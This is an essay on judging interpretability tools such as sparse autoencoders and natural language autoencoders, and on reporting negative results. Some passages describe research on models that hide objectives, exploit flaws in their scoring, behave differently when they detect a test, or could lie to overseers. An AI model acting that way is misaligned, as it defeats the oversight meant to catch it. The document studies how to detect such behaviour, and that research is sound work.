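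The claim should predict behaviour that played no part in forming it. If the engineer noticed the pattern in conversations about savings accounts, a good prediction is that making a question about credit cards more formal will make the model recommend more expensive cards. Researchers at Google DeepMind got a result of this kind after using SAEs to find latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about an entity named in a text. Changing these latents affected whether the model said it didn't know an answer. The researchers had not used such answers in their search, which matters because it is easy to find some direction that disrupts them.

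Someone should also check the prediction without using the method that suggested it. Counting which cards the chatbot recommends is a much better check than a second latent from the same SAE, which is poor confirmation because its label may be wrong for the same reason as the first one's.

The pattern may have other explanations. Formal customers may write longer messages or mention larger sums, so the engineer should change only the message's style. The pattern might also appear in any network, which the engineer can check by using networks with random weights as controls.

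Finally, someone who only read the transcripts might have found the same thing. To test this, the bank could give colleagues the same conversations and number of hours, but no latents. The colleagues must not know the answer, since nearly any discovery looks obvious afterwards. If they find the pattern too, the claim is still true, but the SAE deserves little credit for the discovery.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

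Some of the newest tools for discovery describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation contains, so researchers cannot check a description directly. They count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

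Training has three steps:

1. The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token, in a middle or late layer. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes each text up to that point.
2. They fine-tune the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such an activation as input.
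3. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards it for those that lead to a small reconstruction error. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty for straying too far from the original style of writing helps keep the text readable.

The researchers measure the result by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

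where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E the average over many texts. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone typically give 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not directly reward true statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, and that training hardly changes how often they occur. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes.

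Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one autoencoder on implausible descriptions. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, with a fraction of variance explained of 0.68 against 0.70. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

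### A model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, which mentioned vodka, the model switched to Russian. The descriptions of its activations had referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", as if the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples that matched.

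This is good confirmation because reading training data does not depend on the autoencoder. In another case, the researchers used descriptions to explain why Opus 4.6 reported its own answer to an arithmetic problem, 491, when a rigged tool had returned 492. They checked that explanation with a graph of SAE latents, which is a separate method but could also misrepresent the model. Even finding malformed examples in the training data doesn't prove that they caused the language switching, because a large data set probably contains many unrelated faults. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test.

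Some of the hypothesis's predictions also held. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then looked at five conversations in which the model switched languages, each to a different one, and the descriptions mentioned the right language well before each switch. However, all five conversations ended in a switch. Conversations that stayed in English would show how often the descriptions mention a foreign language when no switch follows.

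The champagne test makes it unlikely that the word "vodka" caused the switch. The descriptions also rarely mentioned languages other than the one the model switched to, so random mentions of languages don't explain the result. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model, so it may have learned the same faulty association and produced "Russian" itself from ordinary clues in the activation. A verbalizer that started from a copy saved before fine-tuning could test this. The distinction made little difference to the engineers, because both explanations point to the same training data.

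The comparison with a reader of the transcripts is the weakest part of the case. Any reader can see that the model answered an English question in Russian, and an obvious next step is to look for training examples with a prompt in one language and a response in another. A simple language-identification program could list them. The autoencoder did suggest a more specific fault, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question to a supervised tool would have led them to the same observation. That is a reason to prefer an autoencoder to an activation oracle, but not to reading the transcripts, which doesn't require examining activations at all. The claim about the training data is well supported, but we don't know whether the autoencoder was necessary to find the faulty examples. The researchers could test this by giving the same transcripts to several engineers, giving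 half of the engineers the autoencoder's descriptions as well, and recording how long each takes to find the fault.

### Whether descriptions add anything to the input text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a description of the activation can be accurate but reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn by reading the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests two older methods for this problem. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model while it completes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about all the activations in a layer.

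Earlier studies had tested such methods with factual questions, for example about the currency of a country named in the text. Li and colleagues put the same questions to the same model, but gave it the text instead of the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 0.64 from the text alone, 0.64 for LIT and 0.38 for Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B, the scores were 0.68, 0.61 and 0.27, in the same order. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations. An ordinary Llama that answered from the reconstructed text also averaged 0.64. A good score on these questions may therefore show only that the activations preserve the text.

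A better test needs facts that only the model under study has learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, which the verbalizer had not been trained on. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In an easier version, the attributes were real and matched the stereotypes for each name, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, so the verbalizer had mostly been inferring the country from the name.

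They then trained the verbalizer, but not the model under study, on the invented facts, so a faithful description could not have contained the answers. LIT's accuracy still averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, about the same as the 0.24 it scored when both models had been trained on the facts, so its answers apparently came from the verbalizer's own training.

The invented facts may also have been hard to read from the activations. A linear probe trained to read them averaged only 0.25, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so the zeros may be weaker evidence against the verbalizers than they seem. Li and colleagues also used 8-billion-parameter models and did not test natural language autoencoders, which are trained differently. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own evaluations. They think a language model given the full input would probably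 do well on all of them, and they use them only to compare autoencoders with each other.

Their stronger evidence concerns whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested, which is often unclear from the transcript. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 sets the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

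A verbalizer might write "benchmark" only because a question looks like one. The researchers tried to exclude such cases, and also rewrote the questions in 11 sets to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in every set, but that would also happen if the descriptions only reflected the style of the questions. Question style is a less likely explanation for the steering results. Adding a direction for test awareness raised the rate in all six sets they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate, so the descriptions respond to changes inside the model.

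Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not show that simpler methods would miss Opus 4.6's suspicions that it was being tested. An LLM judge could read the transcripts and say which look like tests, or someone could ask Opus 4.6 whether it suspects a test. They accept that asking might work, but object that the question could prompt the model to work out something it had not noticed before, and that a deceptive model could lie.

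They also gave an autoencoder to AI agents auditing a model that secretly exploits flaws in its scoring system. This was a version of the model that Marks and colleagues' human teams had audited, and it had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Some agents found the objective without access to any training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so it may have reported what it had itself learned in training, as LIT did. That would not matter to an auditor, but it matters for the claim that the activations contained the secret. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system, which supports that claim. A direct control would have the same verbalizer describe activations from the original model, which never learned about the study. A simple search of the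 early training data also worked well in this audit, and adding the autoencoder to it brought no benefit.

### Telling a true description from a false one

Writing a description that picks out the right activation is much easier than writing one that is correct. Denamganaï's October 2026 draft tests both with a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Having people judge every description would take too long, so the draft uses a surrogate reader instead. The surrogate uses the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, then selects the description whose activation is closest in direction to the real one.

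The true account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat accounts in which another model had changed a single claim only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, 35 conversations). One such change turned a user's question about trademark compliance into one about copyright.

This is unsurprising, because the training procedure never requires a description to rule out a similar but false one. Changing one claim to make a description false increased the angle between the surrogate reader's reconstruction and the real activation by only 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased the angle by 1.78 degrees.

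The result comes from one checkpoint and one random seed, and it may not apply to a human reader. Denamganaï argues that the surrogate should do better than a person because it sees the real activation and was trained together with the verbalizer. But comparing angles may waste information. On the easier task of distinguishing original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones, a probe on the reconstructor's output succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for comparing angles.

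The test also assumes that the original descriptions are true, which is doubtful because these tools often produce made-up details. If half of the replaced claims were already false, and the surrogate reader did no better than chance on those, an overall accuracy of 60.2% would mean it got about 70% of the others right.

Denamganaï did not run a baseline that reads only the transcript. It would probably do very well, because each rival's false claim is one that does not appear in the conversation. The experiment therefore shows a weakness on claims people can check without the tool. It does not test claims about what a model intends, which are the main reason to want such a tool.

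### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

SAEs can list concepts without a researcher specifying which ones to look for, though they can't produce a paragraph describing an activation. Peng and colleagues argue that listing unspecified concepts is what SAEs are good for. A probe or a prompt works well for a known concept, but the researcher has to supply that concept, and sometimes they are still trying to find out what it is.

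One of their two main examples is work by Rajiv Movva and colleagues on why some news headlines get more clicks than others. An SAE breaks the headlines down into concepts, a statistical test selects those that predict clicks, and a language model puts them into words. One of the selected concepts was surprise, which is a familiar idea, but the researchers did not have to guess in advance that it mattered.

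The natural text-only baseline is a language model that reads popular and unpopular headlines and suggests differences between them. Movva and colleagues compared their method with several that generate hypotheses from text, and reported that theirs produced about twice as many statistically significant findings on real data. This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for analysing text. However, the discovery is about headlines and does not show how a language model works.

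In the other example, which does concern a model, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that the model already represents "rabbit" as a candidate rhyme before it starts the second line. Readers can't tell this from the poem, because it would look the same if the model had selected the rhyme at the last moment.

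Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to find a similar plan in Opus 4.6. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. When they applied it just before the second line, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" about half the time. They note that the direction might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Another of their experiments avoided this problem. Users asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit mentioned no number. Steering with this edit also worked better than steering with a random direction.

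Peng and colleagues' distinction explains many but not all of the results for SAEs. Audits search for unknown behaviours, yet SAEs helped little in AuditBench and did not reliably help in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit. The SAE in the second audit had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. Its training data did not include the documents about the invented study. An SAE can therefore help researchers find an unknown concept only if it has already learned a latent for it, and they still have to recognize that latent as important.

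### Whether usefulness is the right test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in December 2025 that researchers should judge most of their work by whether it helps with a concrete task. As part of its pragmatic vision, the team recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, such as catching a model that schemes against its developers.

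The team's best argument comes from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error would have to be for the SAE to explain a model, so the team learned little about whether the approach was working. It learned far more from the harmful-intent study, where it tested a concrete prediction about SAEs and found it mostly wrong.

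This approach still leaves room for understanding, because a proxy task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do if an explanation is right. The team also values curiosity, but wants researchers to limit how long they explore before checking a finding against some task. Internally, the team aims to see within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

One objection is that a proxy task becomes a worse measure of its goal once people optimize for it. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by noticing only open admissions, and advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies. But researchers can't tell from this advice when a proxy has stopped measuring the goal. They would have to measure the goal itself, which usually concerns future models that nobody can test yet. Critics also worry that if a field keeps only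 the methods that win, research that explains something without improving a score will gradually disappear, because working with a model's internals takes more effort than using the black-box methods it has to compete with.

Drift is a good reason to use several proxy tasks and hold some back, as researchers do with test data. It is a weaker reason to do without them, because reconstruction error and a researcher's feeling of understanding are also proxies. People got that feeling too easily from saliency maps.

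Another objection is that understanding often takes a long time to become useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use mechanics or evolution, and they might never have developed these theories if they had pursued only ideas with a foreseeable use. If a breakthrough in understanding intelligence is possible, researchers focused on small, measurable improvements could miss it. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it suspects that too many already do because they enjoy it. Stories about Newton also leave out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. Timing matters a lot too, since an insight that takes 20 years to become useful won't help with a dangerous system that arrives in five.

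Even if a theory takes decades to become useful, people can often test it much sooner. In 1862, Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 cm long, and predicted that a moth with an equally long tongue must exist. Naturalists described the moth in 1903. The prediction had no practical use, but it tested his theory.

Potts defends the field more broadly. He thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect every part, and biologists have not given up. He compares engineers who see no need for theories of AI to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind. He also argues that interpretability has produced improvements. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus built a record-setting image classifier with the help of a method for visualizing what a network responds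 to. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for other kinds of language model.

Potts counts almost any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, even when it is informal. By that definition the field has clearly been useful, but the bank can't use its successes to decide whether to pay for an SAE. Potts concedes that, as of August 2025, he could not point to a success story in safety. The discovery of the malformed training data behind the Russian answers is now a candidate, provided that someone reading the transcripts would not have found the data as quickly.

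If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would for now rely on large teams of people and AIs testing its behaviour. But he would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. On this view, losing to a prompt or a transcript reader today is weak evidence against an interpretability method, since behavioural tests mostly still work. Researchers can already compare the methods in harder cases by building models that behave differently when they detect a test, as Hua and others did with type hints.

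## Reporting a negative result

In the bank's test with 5,000 conversations, the list of SAE latents raised the judge's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and the 90% interval excluded the 2-point gain needed to justify using it. If the bank reports only that the list did not help, a sceptical reader may suspect that the engineer picked a bad layer or spent a week on the judge's prompt and an hour on the list, or that a bug kept the list from reaching the judge.

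### What to include

| Item, in order | What it lets a reader rule out |
| --- | --- |
| The claim tested, and why anyone expected a gain | The researchers changed the question after seeing the answer |
| The baselines, and the effort spent on each | The method lost because it got less tuning |
| The difference, with its interval | The test was too small to find a gain |
| The smallest worthwhile gain, and where it comes from | The researchers picked a standard that suited the result |
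| Every variant tried | An obvious version was missing, or a better one went unreported |
| A check that the method worked at all | A bug or a broken SAE caused the failure |
| Likely causes of the failure | A simple, known fix would have reversed the result |
| The scope | The result already covers the reader's own case |
| Code and data | The researchers made a mistake they did not notice |

A report of a negative result should describe the work on the method in at least as much detail as the work on the baseline, because readers will suspect that the researchers neglected the method, just as they suspect a neglected baseline when the method wins. Smith and colleagues do this well. After their first disappointing results on harmful intent, they suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too few real chats, so they retrained some from scratch on chats and fine-tuned others. They also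 varied the starting point, reset a share of the latents to random values before fine-tuning, and mixed the probe's training prompts into the data. The versions trained on chats all did about equally well, and none matched the linear probe.

A list of variants is most useful if it includes the reason for each one. Denamganaï, who tested whether a reader can tell a true description of an activation from a false one, needed a control in which single words changed without making a checkable claim false. The draft describes a series of ways to swap the words and explains which flaw in each led to the next. For example, words borrowed from other conversations could make the description ungrammatical, so the next version matched parts of speech. The true description beat the altered ones in 48 to 51% of comparisons for all six ways of swapping words, so the choice of method made little difference.

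The check that the method works should cover every stage at which it could break. Replacing the list with the correct answer shows whether the judge reads that part of the prompt, but the latents could still be wrong. The engineer could also ask the judge to tell from the list alone whether a conversation is about mortgages. A more demanding test is to plant a signal. Denamganaï suggests steering a model while leaving the transcript unchanged, which gives two internal states that no one could tell apart better than chance from the transcript alone. If the judge can't distinguish them with the list either, the method misses a signal that is known to be there, and its failure on fraud is unsurprising.

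The report should distinguish the likely causes that the researchers tested from those they only guessed. For example, Smith and colleagues tested whether their SAEs lose relevant information, but only guessed that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts.

Releasing code also helps others check favourable results. Cooney and colleagues found the wrong alarm threshold in a well-known deception probe because its developers had published their code. A bank can't publish its customers' conversations, but it can publish a table of each conversation's score (+1, −1 or 0) and an anonymous label for the script it followed, so that anyone can recalculate the gain and its interval. A released test may also remain useful after the method it tested has failed. Smith and colleagues point out that Farrell and colleagues' test of SAEs for unlearning became part of SAEBench, a benchmark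 for later SAEs.

### Wording the scope

One experiment can support the conclusion that "these SAEs did not improve this probe on these data", but not that "SAEs do not work", which covers SAEs, tasks and uses that nobody tested. A practical rule is to generalise only over things the study varied. Kantamneni and colleagues can draw some conclusions about classification tasks in general because they used 113 of them. The bank used one judge and one family of SAEs, so its conclusion should name both.

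Seemingly minor differences between studies can affect their results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, compares the study of 113 tasks with more favourable work by Gallifant and colleagues, whose neural baseline used only the activation at the last token. The two studies also differ in how they combine information across tokens and in which latents and classifiers they use. The survey concludes that the results need not contradict each other, and warns against attributing the disagreement to a single difference.

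*HiPACE* (2026) is a good example of how to word a negative result exactly. It studies feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover. For example, a latent for animals might not activate when the text mentions a dog. The researchers had registered a prediction that a correlation across 80 families of nouns would be negative, but it was +0.41. This was partly because families with fewer words score higher by chance, and correcting for this brought the correlation close to zero. The paper concludes that the prediction failed under the registered measure and remains open under the corrected one, so readers can tell which measure was planned.

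The same passage shows why readers need the numbers as well as the wording. According to the paper, only 0.4% of random permutations gave a correlation as negative as the observed one, but its p-value of 0.996 means that 99.6% did.

A very narrow scope also makes a result less useful to others. An engineer at another bank wants to know whether a list of latents is worth trying, and a result about one judge and one set of conversations doesn't settle that. The first bank can give an opinion on the wider question if it separates the opinion from the result and names the other evidence behind it.

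### Two model abstracts

These abstracts use the invented figures from the bank's plan, plus one more for the check that the method works. The first abstract reports the negative result.

> Adding a list of active SAE latents did not improve an LLM judge's detection of fraud enough to cover its cost. The judge classified 5,000 conversations from one bank, each following a different script, with and without the list. It was right only with the list on 210 conversations and only without it on 190, a gain of 0.4 percentage points (90% interval −0.3 to 1.1). Before the test, the bank set 2 points as the smallest gain that would cover the cost. Engineers tried 26 layers for the list and 26 prompts for the judge alone, and chose one of each using separate validation data. From the list alone, the judge could identify whether a conversation was about mortgages in 94% of cases, so the list did contain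 usable information. The result applies to one family of SAEs, one judge and one bank's customers. Code and anonymised scores are available.

The second reports the smaller test.

> It is unclear whether a list of active SAE latents improves an LLM judge's fraud detection enough to be worthwhile. The judge classified 500 conversations from one bank, each following a different script. It classified 440 correctly without the list and 448 with it, a gain of 1.6 percentage points (90% interval −0.5 to 3.7). The interval includes zero and also gains well above 2 points, which the bank had set beforehand as the smallest worthwhile gain. Engineers tried 26 layers for the list and 26 prompts for the judge alone, and chose one of each using separate validation data. If the list has no effect, a test with about 1,240 conversations would have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 2 points. Code and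 anonymised scores are available.

The second abstract does not suggest why the list failed, since the test did not establish that it did. It also avoids the phrase "no significant gain", which many readers would misunderstand. Its most useful sentence is probably the estimate of how much data a better test needs, because another team can act on it.

### Google DeepMind's decision about SAEs

Smith and colleagues published their 2025 result as a blog post, in a collection of findings that they did not think would make a good paper. The post covers variants, causes and scope well. For instance, it says that the team can't confidently extrapolate from the result to other kinds of unfamiliar data. But its text gives no intervals for the main comparison, and the team had not set the smallest gain that would be worthwhile. The team hoped that SAEs would beat the linear probe, but would also have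 taken a close result as a good sign if the SAE probe worked in a different way.

The task was also too easy. The linear probe was almost perfect, so the experiment could show that SAEs did worse but left them almost no room to do better. Researchers can catch this problem in advance with a pilot. If the baseline leaves less room for improvement than the smallest worthwhile gain, they need a harder task.

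In the same post, the team announced that it was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It was not giving up on SAEs and still expected them to help with exploring mysterious failures, but it suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The team said that the harmful-intent result alone would not have justified this decision. In the discussion that followed, a team member gave three reasons for it: several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown flaws such as missing concepts, and most of the successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. The same person found it awkward to present the overall judgement together with just one of the experiments behind it. Many readers will remember only the experiment, so a report that announces a decision should list the other evidence alongside it.

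Marks thought the experiment was valuable but disagreed about what it had tested. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better if they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, with nothing missing, a probe restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by excluding those that respond to irrelevant patterns.

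The team member replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks has the better argument about what we can conclude about SAEs in general from the experiment. Smith and colleagues acknowledge in the post that they had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The team is right about the practical question, since anyone who wants to detect harmful intent should use the linear probe.

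Marks also complained that researchers often choose tasks on which interpretability has little chance of helping. He would prefer tasks where nobody has labelled data that separate the right reason for an answer from the wrong one. In one such task, a classifier must learn people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender always go together. Researchers can find and remove the latents for gender without needing examples that break this pattern. But a simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the text, also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than he had thought, though he still expects interpretability to help with harder versions.

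In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, to the company's knowledge, and reports that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes the release as a response to a surge of studies that use SAEs to investigate how models work. This explanation is consistent with the team's earlier post, which had lowered the priority of improving SAEs but not of using them.

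The earlier work also seems to have shaped the new tools. Smith and colleagues had recommended training SAEs on ordinary text and then fine-tuning them on chats, and found a way to suppress latents that are active on a large share of tokens and often seem meaningless. They had also praised a new training method called Matryoshka. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release uses all three ideas, or close versions of them. A report of only the failed comparison would have been much less useful to the people who built the next SAEs.

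The two announcements treat the negative result differently. The one for researchers says that fundamental SAE research remains a low priority and links to the reasons. The one on the company's website says that the tools could help develop protections against jailbreaks, but does not mention the earlier comparison with linear probes. A sentence about that comparison would have helped safety teams choose between the two methods.

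### A post-mortem and a paper with failed predictions

*LLMs Explain't*, a January 2026 paper by Alhassan Abdelhalim and three colleagues, is a post-mortem of an unsuccessful attempt to find out how language models represent abstract linguistic structure. It explains why two standard methods could not show this. Summarising the lesson in *3 papers presented at PerCom2026*, Abdelhalim (2026) writes that popular methods can produce convincing results without revealing how a model works.

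The first method uses attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each earlier position when it processes a token. Treating these patterns as relations between words assumes that an activation in a later layer still represents the token at its position. The researchers tested this assumption and found that it did not hold, because the layers mix information from different tokens.

The second method uses a word's embedding to predict the properties people associate with the word, such as having fur. On one data set, it scored 0.25, close to the highest score it could reach, 0.27. But when the researchers replaced the meaningful categories in the data with random ones, it still scored 0.23. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings contain the meaning of those categories.

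The researchers go further in their conclusion, writing that even randomised features gave very high results, but their own figures don't support this. When they shuffled the features, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and with fully random features it was 0.01. They point out that shuffling also lowers the highest possible score, here to 0.13. However, on another data set with a different measure, the real features scored 0.74 out of a possible 0.90, and the shuffled ones only 0.30 out of 0.59. So the method probably picks up some meaning, along with a lot that is unrelated to meaning.

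Denamganaï's draft reports that two of its four predictions failed. It predicted that fluent false claims would be harder to reject than mechanical word swaps, but they were easier to reject, by 10 to 15 percentage points. It also predicted that the two halves of the autoencoder had developed a private language, so that an outside model's rewording would badly damage the reconstruction. The typical rewording did only about 2% as much damage as substituting a description of another activation. Because the draft reports both failures, readers can judge the two successful predictions against all four.

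Denamganaï argues, less convincingly, that the first failure strengthens the main finding that the descriptions barely help to tell true accounts from false ones. But if false claims are easier to reject than meaningless swaps, the descriptions contain some information about what is true, which weakens that finding. The evidence is slight either way, with p-values of 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075 for the three versions of the test.

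One of the successful predictions also had a poor criterion. It counted as confirmed if the 95% interval for how often the true account wins included 50%. The interval ran from 47% to 73%. Smaller tests have wider intervals, so collecting less data makes such a prediction easier to confirm. An equivalence test would have required the whole interval to lie below some useful level, such as 60%.

### Incentives and outlets

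The best evidence of publication bias comes from outside machine learning. In 2014, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments run through the same survey programme, which let them include unpublished ones. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Journals were therefore only part of the problem, because researchers never submitted many of their null results.

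Machine learning has no comparable record of the experiments people started, so the evidence is mostly indirect. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences. They reproduced seven, and simple methods often beat six of those. This would be expected if weak baselines help papers get accepted, but carelessness could produce the same pattern.

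Several outlets now welcome negative results. The workshops I Can't Believe It's Not Better and Insights from Negative Results in NLP began in 2020. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that started in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, so a paper doesn't have to beat the best previous results.

*LLMs Explain't* appeared at PerFail, a workshop on negative results in pervasive computing, the field that builds computers into everyday objects and surroundings. The workshop is small, with five paper presentations in 2026 according to University of Duisburg-Essen's *VS at PerCom 2026* (2026), but PerCom's *List of Accepted Workshops* includes another edition for 2027. Papers can have at most six pages, so researchers with many variants to report will have to put the full list online. PerFail's definition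 of a negative result also covers well-run studies that find nothing significant, so the bank's test with 500 conversations would qualify even though its result is inconclusive.

Preregistration can remove part of the incentive to find a positive result if reviewers decide whether to accept a paper before the results exist. At a NeurIPS 2020 workshop, reviewers judged proposals before the researchers ran their experiments. Psychology has more experience with this format. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers use the format for ideas they already doubt.

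### The objection that the experiment was badly done

A bug, a badly trained SAE or an inexperienced engineer can make a good method fail, while success usually requires everything to work. Readers can therefore object that a negative result reflects a poor implementation rather than a bad method. This objection was partly right about *AxBench*, because researchers later got much better steering from SAEs by choosing and labelling latents more carefully, although prompting stayed ahead. The PerFail workshop doesn't accept papers about coding errors, because you can't tell from a bug whether the idea was bad.

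But carelessness can also make a method win a comparison, for instance if nobody tunes the baseline or if test labels leak into training. Favourable results deserve the same suspicion, and most of the items listed above would help readers judge them too.

A working check and released code catch most bugs, but critics can still say that an expert could have made the method work. The bank can reduce that doubt by asking someone who believes in the list to set it up before the test, agree that the task is fair, and write down what result would change their mind. Marks raised his objection after Smith and colleagues had published. If they had asked him beforehand, they could have added a version in which people choose the latents that the probe may use.
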